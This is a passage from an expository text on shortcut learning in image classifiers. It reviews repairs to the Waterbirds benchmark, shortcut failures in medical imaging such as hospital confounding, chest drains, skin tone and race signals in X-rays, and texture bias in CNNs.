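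Regularization alone lowers accuracy on the worst group. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty but left the groups unweighted, that accuracy fell from 60.0% to 21.3%. With a single pass through the data, it was 6.7%. A network that can't memorize the exceptions gets them wrong if training gives them no extra weight. With both regularization and reweighting, accuracy on the worst group was 88.0% after a search over settings, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training after the same search.

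Another option is to discard images at random until every group is as small as the smallest. This leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images, less than 5% of the training set. Unlike reweighting, discarding changes how much a network has to memorize. A network that relies on the background would have to memorize 112 of the 224 images, compared with 240 of the original 4,795. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that larger networks did better on the worst group after discarding, but worse after reweighting.

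### Group distributionally robust optimization

Equal weights assume that all the groups are equally hard. Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, drops this assumption and minimizes the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At every step it raises the weight of a group with a high loss, rescales the weights so that they add up to one, and then updates the network using the new weights. If waterbirds on land stay difficult after landbirds on water have become easy, the algorithm shifts weight to the group of waterbirds on land.

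Group DRO has the same weakness as reweighting, because once a network fits every training image, no group is left to improve. With standard settings, it reached 76.9% accuracy on the worst group. A strong penalty on large weights raised this to 84.6%. The remaining errors came mostly from the smallest group, where the network was 15.4 percentage points less accurate on test images than on training images, compared with 1.0 for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training images in the group and $C$ is a constant they tuned. This term is about eight times as large for 56 images as for 3,498, so small groups get more emphasis in training. It raised accuracy on the worst group to 90.5%, and a wider search over settings raised it to 91.4%.

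Average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5% in that comparison. Some loss is to be expected, because the background helps on images that resemble the training set. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that such a trade-off exists in a simpler setting. Whether a 3.5-point loss is acceptable depends on where the classifier will be used. Someone who expects 95% of waterbirds to be on water might reasonably keep the original classifier.

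### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) showed in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that the repairs described so far often retrain more of the network than necessary. They trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then tested it on birds against a plain grey background. Accuracy on the worse of the two classes was 93.7%, compared with 73.8% on the worst group of normal test images. A network trained only on images where every bird appeared on its usual background still reached 94% on grey. So both networks had learned to recognize the birds, but their final answers depended too much on the background.

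The last layer of a network computes that answer as a weighted sum of features from the earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues replaced this layer with one trained on a small balanced dataset and kept the rest of the network fixed. Training the new layer is just logistic regression and takes minutes. The resulting network reached 92.9% accuracy on the worst group and 94.2% on average.

The balanced images came from the validation set, which is labelled images that engineers use to choose settings. The makers of Waterbirds had deliberately balanced its backgrounds too, so it contains 133 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Other methods had used these images only to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such images should train on them, which seems right, but then part of the gain comes from additional data. Sagawa and colleagues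 had already warned that a validation set is usually as skewed as the training set. If this one were, it would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land.

The method also depends on the earlier layers having learned the right features. The network had been pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of birds. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, instead trained networks from scratch to tell cats from dogs in images with four artificial shortcuts, such as a coloured tint and a border. Randomizing the shortcuts and retraining the whole network gave 71.3% on the worst group, but retraining only the last layer gave 19.0%, apparently because the network had never learned what cats and dogs look like. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined the method on medical data as well and concluded that it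 can improve results on the worst group but remains susceptible to shortcuts.

### How much the complex methods add

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared the main methods under equal conditions, testing each with 50 random combinations of settings and running every combination five times. The table shows accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds from this comparison, next to the results of Sagawa and colleagues (2019), Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) and Alavi (2026).

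| Method | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% | 85.5% | 74.9% | 74.1% |
| Reweighting groups | 88.0% | 87.6% | – | – |
| Discarding to equal groups | – | 89.1% | – | – |
| Group DRO | 91.4% | 87.1% | – | 86.3% |
| Retraining the last layer | – | – | 92.9% | 92.2% |

In the 2021 comparison, throwing away 95% of the images did at least as well as group DRO, and the differences between the three repairs were within the margin of error. Discarding images was also about seven times as fast as group DRO. But on a text dataset, group DRO beat the best simple method by more than eight points. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the shortcut there helps with only a small share of the examples, so balancing does more harm than good. Simple balancing may be enough only when one shortcut dominates the data, as it does in Waterbirds.

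The results for ordinary training are more surprising, ranging from 63.7% to 85.5% with the same kind of network on the same dataset. If 85.5% is the right baseline, repairing the data adds less than four percentage points, and much of the improvement in the older papers came from comparing against a poorly tuned network.

But the tuning relied on group labels, because Idrissi and colleagues picked the settings that gave the best accuracy on the worst validation group. When they picked by average accuracy instead, accuracy on the worst group fell by an average of 10 to 24 points across Waterbirds and three other datasets, depending on the method. Knowing the groups mattered more for choosing between networks than for training them, so an engineer with only a few hundred group labels should probably use them for validation images.

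Wrong labels cause part of the remaining error. *MaskTune* (2022) reports that some backgrounds already had birds in them, and that some landbirds were labeled "waterbird" because of similar species names. A species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still has three such birds under "water": the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee. All three names contain the letters "tern", so a text search for terns probably picked them up. CUB has about 30 test photographs per species, so these three would make up roughly 7% of the test "waterbirds", and a classifier that correctly identified them as landbirds would be marked wrong.

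With both problems corrected, ordinary training reached 80.8% on the worst group. *MaskTune* compares this with the original 60%, but Idrissi and colleagues got their 85.5% on uncorrected data, so the corrections may explain only a little of the difference.

### When nobody has labelled the groups

All the repairs above require knowing, for at least some images, whether the bird is on land or water. In general, the training set alone isn't enough to work this out. If every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water, the same images and labels could train a classifier of birds or a classifier of landscapes, for which the bird would be the shortcut. Someone has to say which classifier is wanted, and Alavi cites a proof by Lin and colleagues that every method needs some outside information of this kind.

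The information can be rough, though. Sagawa and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so a classifier can use gender as a shortcut. Instead of gender labels, the researchers gave group DRO labels for lipstick and four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Accuracy on the worst of the original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the true gender labels and 37.8% with ordinary training.

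Other methods infer the groups from the network's behaviour. *Just Train Twice* (2021) assumes that a briefly trained network relies on the shortcut, so its mistakes are mostly images where the shortcut fails. The method trains one network briefly, adds copies of the training images that this network gets wrong, and trains a second network on the enlarged dataset. In the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues, this was no better than ordinary training on Waterbirds (85.6% against 85.5%), but in Alavi's comparison it gained 6.5 points. The method still needs group labels on the validation set to choose how many copies to make.

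*ExMap* (2024) uses heatmaps like the one that exposed the bubbles in Dietterich's insect photographs. It computes a heatmap for each validation image, sorts the heatmaps into clusters and treats the clusters as groups when retraining the last layer. On Waterbirds this gave 92.5% accuracy on the worst group, almost as high as with the true group labels. On CelebA it gave 84.4%, about four points less than Kirichenko and colleagues got with true labels. The approach suits backgrounds because a heatmap that highlights the forest differs visibly from one that highlights the bird. But *ExMap* also benefits from the balanced validation set, because a cluster of 133 waterbirds on land is much easier to find than a cluster of 14.

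Clusters don't always correspond to shortcuts either. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) describes a method that groups images around learned examples. One of its waterbird groups contains compact diving birds, often in front of bamboo, which is close to the group that matters here, waterbirds on land backgrounds. Another contains gulls standing upright on all sorts of backgrounds.

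Another approach is to remove only the images that cause the poor performance. *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) estimates how each training image affects the classifier's predictions, using an attribution method that a later section explains. It then removes the images that most hurt performance on the groups where the classifier does badly. Balancing Waterbirds means discarding more than 4,500 images, whereas D3M removes a small number and needs no group labels for the training set. It does require knowing which groups the classifier does badly on, and it uses held-out images to decide how many training images to remove.

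After removing images, the engineer should retrain the network from scratch. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) trained a network for 70 passes through data in which a few images contained an artificial pattern, then deleted those images and trained the same network for another 70 passes. On all three datasets, the network relied on the pattern about as much as before. The remaining images don't contain the pattern, so training on them doesn't penalize the network for using it. Retraining the last layer on balanced data works without a fresh start because the balanced data contains many images on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

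More recent methods that don't use group labels have had mixed results. Alavi tested ShortcutProbe, a 2025 method that needs only ordinary class labels on the validation set. It raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.1% to 85.6% on Waterbirds and from 44.8% to 82.4% on CelebA. On Spawrious, another benchmark in which the location predicts the class, worst-group accuracy was 55.1%, the same as with ordinary training, while Group DRO, which uses group labels, reached 80.1%.

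### When there are two shortcuts

Waterbirds has one shortcut and four groups. Each additional shortcut doubles the number of groups and makes the smallest ones much smaller. Suppose a dataset has 4,000 images in each of two classes and two independent shortcuts, each of which holds for 95% of the images. Both shortcuts fail in 0.25% of the images, or 10 per class. Reweighting the groups equally would give each of these images 8,000 / (8 × 10) = 100 times the average weight, and discarding images until the eight groups were equal would leave 80 of the 8,000. With a third such shortcut, the smallest groups would have no images to reweight in most datasets of this size.

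An engineer might therefore prefer to fix one shortcut at a time, but this can strengthen the others. Li and colleagues documented this effect in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). One of their test cases was UrbanCars, a dataset of 8,000 pictures of city and country cars. Each car appears against a city or country background and next to a city or country object. The background and the object both predict the type of car, so the network can use either as a shortcut.

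Alavi reran the main methods on UrbanCars in 2026. Ordinary training reached 20.0% accuracy on the worst group. Just Train Twice raised this to 71.2% and closed the accuracy gap between matching and non-matching backgrounds, but the gap for the objects widened to 16.4 points. Group DRO and last-layer retraining, which used group labels, reached 80.5% and 86.9% on the worst group.

Alavi also explains the effect with a simple model, in which each feature casts a vote. A shortcut that agrees with the label in a fraction $\rho$ of the training images has a vote of strength $s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, and the relevant feature, here the bird, has a vote of strength $s_c$. The classifier is right about an image if

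$$s_c + \sum_{\text{matching}} s_j - \sum_{\text{not matching}} s_j > 0,$$

where the sums run over the shortcuts that match the label in that image and those that don't.

Suppose the background matches the label in 95% of the training images and a watermark matches it in 90%. Their votes are 2.9 and 2.2. Let the bird's vote be 2.0. An image with the right background and the wrong watermark scores 2.0 + 2.9 − 2.2 = 2.7, so the classifier gets it right. If an engineer randomizes the backgrounds in the training set, the background loses its vote. The same image then scores 2.0 − 2.2 = −0.2, and the classifier gets it wrong. The watermark's vote is no stronger than before, but the background's vote no longer offsets it.

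The score for images on which both shortcuts are wrong improves from 2.0 − 2.9 − 2.2 = −3.1 to −0.2. In this model, removing a shortcut never makes the worst group worse, though it can harm other groups. The repair can therefore look like a success or a failure, depending on which groups the engineer measures.

Alavi tested this on a new version of Waterbirds in which a watermark also predicts the class. Alavi had composited the images and so could swap backgrounds and watermarks exactly.

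| Randomized in training | Only background wrong | Only watermark wrong | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | – | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | – | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

Each partial repair made the network a few points worse on images where the other shortcut was wrong, which is the Whac-A-Mole effect the model predicts. But the worst group still gained at least 19 points, so for someone who cares about the worst case, a partial repair was much better than none here. Randomizing both shortcuts also beat the methods that use group labels, which reached at most 89.6%.

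These results depend on perfect image edits. Alavi simulated careless editing by pasting in a bird of the other class without changing the label. When 5% of the edited images had this fault and only the backgrounds were randomized, accuracy on the worst group dropped from 93.4% to 63.4%, lower than without any repair. A real image generator used to change the shortcuts rarely damaged the birds or cars, but across the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic inspection changed the type of background. With the generator's edits, accuracy on the worst group of the original Waterbirds was 80.0%, compared with 94.0% with exact edits.

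Engineers can also randomize only the shortcuts they know about. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that most tests check whether a network avoids specific known shortcuts, and that removing those can push it towards unknown ones. *MiMu* (2025) presents a method for handling several shortcuts at once, but it aims only to reduce their influence and describes their interaction as unknown.

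To see how bad this can get, Alavi added eight artificial shortcuts to the pictures of cats and dogs and randomized four of them. On images where only some of the other four were wrong, accuracy fell by 42 points on average. These other shortcuts were also hard to detect. The usual check is to change one feature of an image and see whether the classifier's answer changes. Here, changing one shortcut rarely changed the answer, because the other seven outweighed it. In three of five runs, this check found no shortcuts. Measuring how far the network's score moved, even when its answer stayed the same, revealed all eight.

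## Chest X-rays and skin photographs

Unlike the shortcut in Waterbirds, which researchers built in, shortcuts in medical datasets come from ordinary practice, such as which scanner a ward uses, when a doctor inserts a tube, or which moles a dermatologist measures. Researchers have traced several failures of medical classifiers to causes like these, and each cause suggests a change to the training set.

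Networks can also tell a patient's recorded race from a chest X-ray, which radiologists generally cannot do. Nobody has located the signal that makes this possible, and networks can still detect it after almost any change that leaves the image usable for diagnosis. Engineers can try to reduce its influence without locating it, but a correction that works in one hospital may fail in another.

### Recognizing the hospital

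For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained networks to detect pneumonia using images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used the Indiana images only for testing.

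The performance measure was the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen image with the disease higher than a randomly chosen image without it. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
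| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did worse at the other. Their results in Indiana were also lower, but only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the difference was within the margin of error.

The network trained on both hospitals seems much better, but only when the test mixes images from both. On each hospital's images separately, it did about as well as the network trained there alone. Most of its apparent advantage came from telling the hospitals apart, because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and simply ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. If $a$ is the share of pneumonia images that come from Mount Sinai, and $b$ is the share of the other images that come from NIH, then

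$$\text{AUC} = \frac{a+b}{2} = \frac{0.915 + 0.799}{2} \approx 0.86.$$

Such a program scored 0.861 on Zech and colleagues' test images, higher than any of their networks scored within a single hospital.

A network can easily learn which hospital a chest X-ray came from. One network trained to do this was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. But erasing the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

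To test whether the difference in disease rates caused the problem, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
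| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The researchers tested their diagnosis by changing the suspected cause, and the failure disappeared. With equal rates, the network performed as well on images from Indiana as on images from the hospitals it was trained on. But an engineer with no outside images would have seen only the AUC fall from 0.899 to 0.739 and would probably have rejected the fix.

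Equal rates may not be the best choice for a new hospital, though. The network trained on all the images from both hospitals, whose rates were very unequal, reached 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.732 for the balanced network. It had far more images to learn from, which may have outweighed the harm from the shortcut. With 39 cases, the margins of error are too wide to be sure.

Part of the difference in disease rates also came from the labels. Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia if the radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. The proper fix for those images is to relabel them.

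### Drains in collapsed lungs

Testing a classifier at another hospital exposes shortcuts specific to the first hospital, but not shortcuts that come from standard medical care, because both hospitals provide that care.

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a tube to drain the air that has leaked into the chest. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set, and the network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

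The overall AUC was 0.87 because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so it mostly measured performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The network did worst on untreated patients, who can die from a collapsed lung.

The difference alone doesn't prove that the network was relying on drains, since lungs that need a drain may also have collapsed further and be easier to recognize. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) gives better evidence from two datasets, where networks predicted a collapsed lung with higher confidence when the image contained a drain, including in images where no lung had collapsed.

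Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also looked for the pattern automatically, by clustering the test images of collapsed lungs by the network's internal features. In a cluster with few errors, 84% of the images showed drains, compared with 17% in a cluster with many errors. On a set of bone and joint X-rays, the same method failed to separate subgroups the team already knew about.

They diagnosed the failure but did not retrain the network to fix it. In principle, an engineer with drain labels could balance the groups as in Waterbirds. But the disease labels need checking too. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that Oakden-Rayner found positive labels on X-rays taken after treatment. If the lung has already re-expanded, such a label trains the network to treat a drain as evidence of a collapsed lung.

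### Rulers and ink

*The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* discusses two similar reports about skin cancer. Esteva and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions, and press coverage later said it was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Dermatologists tend to measure only the lesions that worry them. Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested a commercial classifier on photographs taken before and after doctors marked the lesions with purple ink, and found that the ink raised the classifier's estimated probability of cancer.

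Branwen doubts that either report shows a fault. The ink indicates that a doctor was concerned, which is real evidence of cancer, and existing training sets include inked lesions. Dermatologists are also unlikely to stop measuring suspicious moles. Neither report showed that the classifier did worse in use. Branwen suggests that to find out, researchers would have to run it in several hospitals and follow every patient until the diagnosis was known.

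This objection is sound if the classifier always receives photographs from dermatologists, but much weaker if patients photograph their own moles. Suppose a ruler appears in 60% of the malignant training images and 20% of the benign ones. In these images, a ruler multiplies the odds of cancer by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and the absence of one multiplies them by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. People at home rarely include a ruler, so a classifier that had learned this rule would halve its estimate of the odds for nearly everyone, including those with cancer.

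A ruler in the photograph can mislead even in a clinic. If a dermatologist measures a mole because she suspects cancer, then uses the classifier for a second opinion, it may predict cancer because of the ruler. She may then mistake her own suspicion for independent evidence. Whether a ruler is a shortcut therefore depends on who uses the classifier and for what, which an engineer can't determine by studying the training images.

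### Skin tone and rare diseases

Some failures come from gaps in the training photographs. In *Disparities in Dermatology AI*, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021) assembled the Diverse Dermatology Images, a public collection of pathology-confirmed cases that covers a range of skin tones and includes uncommon diseases. Leading classifiers' AUCs were 29% to 40% lower on this collection than in their original results. An AUC of 0.90, for example, would fall to between 0.54 and 0.64, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

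Daneshjou and colleagues attributed the drop to dark skin tones and uncommon diseases. Training methods designed for robustness could not correct it without diverse training images. Reweighting, for example, can emphasize photographs of dark skin only if the training set contains some. Targeted fine-tuning on such photographs did reduce the gap, according to *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 review.

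This looks like a success for Bob's approach, but researchers disagree about how much of the problem is skin tone. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) found that tone had only a small effect on the same images and attributes more of the problem to the mix of diseases. It cites Rikhye and colleagues, who had reached a similar conclusion about a commercial dermatology system.

The mix of diseases can produce a gap in accuracy between skin tones. Suppose a classifier is right about 90% of common diseases and 60% of rare ones, whatever the patient's skin tone. If common diseases make up 90% of the light-skinned cases in a test but only 60% of the dark-skinned cases, its accuracy is 87% on light skin and 78% on dark skin. To close this gap, the engineer would need photographs of the rare diseases, because more photographs of common diseases on dark skin would do little.

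Other results suggest that diseases missing from the training data matter a great deal. In an analysis of a 2019 skin-imaging competition, the best algorithm's accuracy, averaged over the diagnoses, fell from 82.0% on familiar data to 58.8% on more varied data, and diagnoses absent from training were especially hard. But skin tone remains a possible explanation. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, which combined 18 studies, found that accuracy tended to be higher on lighter skin.

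The measurements are uncertain. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* points out that the Diverse Dermatology Images dataset is small compared with the large X-ray collections, and that the Fitzpatrick scale, which many of these studies use, was not designed to measure skin tone in general.

### Recorded race in X-rays

People can count how many photographs show dark skin, but they cannot see the signal that Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) studied in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. The researchers trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. On chest X-rays, the AUC for Black patients was 0.98 to 0.99 on new images from the same source and 0.96 to 0.98 on images from other sources. Networks also predicted race from mammograms, CT scans and X-rays of hands and necks, but less accurately.

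Gichoya and colleagues then tested possible explanations. They tried to predict race from some suspected factors alone, and removed others from the X-rays to check whether a network could still predict race.

| Suspected factor | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age | Predict race from these two alone | 0.61 |
| Disease | Predict race from the disease labels alone | at most 0.61 |
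| Age, sex, disease and body build | Predict race from all of these | at most 0.65 |
| Disease | Use only X-rays labelled as showing no disease | 0.95 |
| Bone density | Clip the brightest pixels, which mostly show bone | 0.95 to 0.96 |

Differences between scanners or hospitals did not explain the result either, since networks trained on images from one type of machine or one location could still recognize race. Training on a dataset with an equal distribution of diseases had a larger effect, lowering the AUC to 0.75. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, so the smaller training set may account for some of that drop.

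They also filtered the images to find out which features revealed race. Blurring away fine detail had little effect on the predictions until the image was visibly ruined. When another filter removed the coarse shapes, the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray, but a network could still predict race from it.

The preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), reports that the AUC for Black patients fell as image resolution decreased, from 0.97 at 320 × 320 pixels to 0.92 at 80 × 80, 0.79 at 32 × 32 and 0.63 at 4 × 4.

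The researchers also divided each X-ray into nine equal squares. Blanking out any one square left the AUC for white patients at 0.90 or 0.91, about the same as with the whole image. A network that saw only one square had an AUC between 0.60 and 0.88, depending on the square. Heatmaps showed no consistent pattern, and covering the areas they highlighted reduced the AUC but did not eliminate the signal.

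Gichoya and colleagues could not identify any feature that explained the result, though they said a combination of factors might be partly responsible.

### Why there is nothing obvious to delete

A combination of many weak clues would behave much as these X-rays did. Suppose an image contains $n$ independent clues to race, each so weak that it gives an AUC of only 0.55. If the clues follow normal distributions, a network that combines them in the best way has

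$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{n}\;\Phi^{-1}(0.55)\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 270 such clues, the AUC is 0.98. Deleting a ninth of them lowers it only to 0.97, and deleting half still leaves 0.93. A network that sees only a ninth of the clues still reaches 0.75. No single clue is worth finding, because removing it would change almost nothing.

An engineer can paste a bird onto a new background or crop out a ruler, but the signal for race is spread throughout the image. Gichoya and colleagues could suppress it only by degrading the image so badly that they would expect diagnosis to suffer severely too.

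Balancing doesn't require finding the clues, but it does require a variable to balance, and race is the only obvious one. An engineer could equalize disease rates across racial groups, as Zech and colleagues did across hospitals. A network could then no longer improve its guesses about disease just by recognizing race. But this requires records of race, which were missing for 15% of the patients in MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from a Boston hospital, and 28% of those in Stanford's CheXpert. Balancing also leaves the clues in the images, so the network might use them again if someone later trains it on unbalanced data.

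Part of the diffuse cause may be identifiable. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links the signal to the settings technicians use to take the images, and reports that reducing the influence of these settings also reduced underdiagnosis. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted race less accurately from heart ultrasound and generalized poorly to other institutions. The networks seemed to rely on known differences between the patient groups.

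### Whether diagnoses depend on race

A network that can recognize race doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose disease. Gichoya and colleagues did not test for new differences in diagnostic accuracy and relied on earlier work by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who had found that networks missed disease more often in Black patients. If networks do use race in diagnosis, radiologists would struggle to notice, because they can't see the signs of race in the X-rays.

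Sutariya and Petersen (2026) summarize evidence against this in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*. Glocker and colleagues found that such gaps tend to disappear after accounting for age, sex and the mix of diseases. They also found that networks trained to diagnose a single disease carried about as much information about race as a network trained only on ImageNet's everyday photographs. The diagnostic networks should have carried more if training on X-rays had taught them to rely on race.

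Zech and colleagues had stronger evidence about hospitals because they changed the disease rates and saw the accuracy change. The finding that a network can recognize race is comparable only to their finding that a network can identify the hospital. It shows that a shortcut is available, but a separate experiment is needed to test whether a diagnostic network uses it.

Newer studies have tried to compare demographic groups more fairly. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models*, from November 2026, tests models that combine images and text. It gives every group the same mix of findings and labels, so that differences in disease between groups can't be mistaken for differences in how the model treats them.

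### Repairs in new hospitals

Sutariya and Petersen tested three ways of altering X-rays to weaken the signal. They trained networks to diagnose disease on 34,400 images from MIMIC-CXR, then froze them and measured how well their internal features predicted race. They repeated the tests on CheXpert. The last column of the table gives the average difference in diagnostic AUC between racial groups.

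| Change to the images | Race AUC, MIMIC-CXR | Race AUC, CheXpert | Diagnosis AUC, CheXpert | Gap between groups, CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Crop to a box around the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
| Black out everything but the lungs | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |
| Adjust local contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |

The paper recommends cropping, which slightly reduced both the race signal and the gap on CheXpert with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. On MIMIC-CXR it reduced neither. Results for the other methods suggest that weakening the signal and narrowing the gap are separate goals. Blacking out the background weakened the signal most but didn't change the gap. Adjusting the contrast narrowed the gap a little without changing the signal. All of these differences are small.

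Even the unaltered images in Sutariya and Petersen's study gave a fairly weak signal of race. In the preprint by Banerjee and colleagues, features from a disease-detecting network predicted race with an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal X-rays, kept one image per patient, and randomly rotated and flipped the images during training. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but these routine precautions may have weakened the signal more than the special treatments did.

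A more direct approach is to correct the network until its errors are similar across groups. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, tested this on X-rays, skin images and eye images, including six chest X-ray datasets from around the world. Removing demographic shortcuts made the networks fairer on images from the sources they had trained on, without reducing their performance. But the networks were not reliably fairer on images from other sources. One likely reason is that a correction fits one hospital's mix of patients, diseases and scanners, which differs from the mix at other hospitals. The 2023 preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, warns that a developer's assurance of fairness at the time of testing does not guarantee fairness in new settings.

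Adding images of neglected groups might transfer better to new settings. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to create examples of rare conditions and underrepresented groups. Hospitals often can't collect enough real ones, because the conditions are rare and expert labels are expensive. A generator can also reproduce features that nobody has named, which helps when the cause of a failure is spread across many of them. But it has to learn what a rare disease looks like on dark skin from the same photographs that were too few for the classifier. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites evidence that generators can underrepresent darker skin or produce skin images that are unreliable for diagnosis.

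The results for overall accuracy are more encouraging. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, found that networks used at new hospitals lost up to 24% of their specificity, the share of healthy patients they correctly clear. Training on images from several centres helped, and so did generated images, which raised one network's AUC on outside data from 0.836 to 0.933. That gain is a single case, and a higher average doesn't show that every group benefited.

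In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, who co-led the study by Yang and colleagues, advises hospitals to train models on their own data when they have enough. A model trained this way doesn't have to transfer to a new hospital, but Zech and colleagues found that shortcuts can also arise within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

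The researchers noticed the reversed images only when they looked through them by hand. Hospitals usually look for groups on which a classifier performs poorly by sorting test images by recorded details such as age or sex. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this misses failures that depend on unrecorded properties of the image signal.

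## Repainted images and the reliance on texture

Changing the training images can fix a failure even if the diagnosis behind the change is wrong. In 2018, researchers concluded that networks trained on ImageNet recognize objects mainly by texture, such as fur or skin, and that this makes them fail on noisy images. They repainted the training photographs so that texture no longer predicted the label. Networks trained on both the original and the repainted images were more accurate on images with noise, snow and most other corruptions. Later experiments confirmed the improvement but suggested that it had little to do with texture.

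Texture is a less obvious shortcut than a background or a chest drain, because an elephant's skin is part of the elephant. It becomes a shortcut only in images where noise or a similar distortion destroys it.

### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, studied convolutional neural networks (CNNs) such as ResNet-50, which check every position in an image for the same small patterns. Earlier evidence suggested that CNNs could classify images without using shapes. A CNN limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of most objects, had the right answer among its top five predictions for 70.0% of ImageNet's test photographs, compared with 92.9% for ResNet-50.

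Geirhos and colleagues made cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, to test which of the two networks follow. They started with 160 photographs of objects and 48 of textures, from 16 categories. Bottles have no distinctive texture, so for their texture they used photographs of many bottles side by side. They then used style transfer, which redraws one picture in the style of another, to produce 1,280 images, including a cat with an elephant's skin. People saw each image for a fraction of a second and chose one of the 16 categories.

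The shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture:

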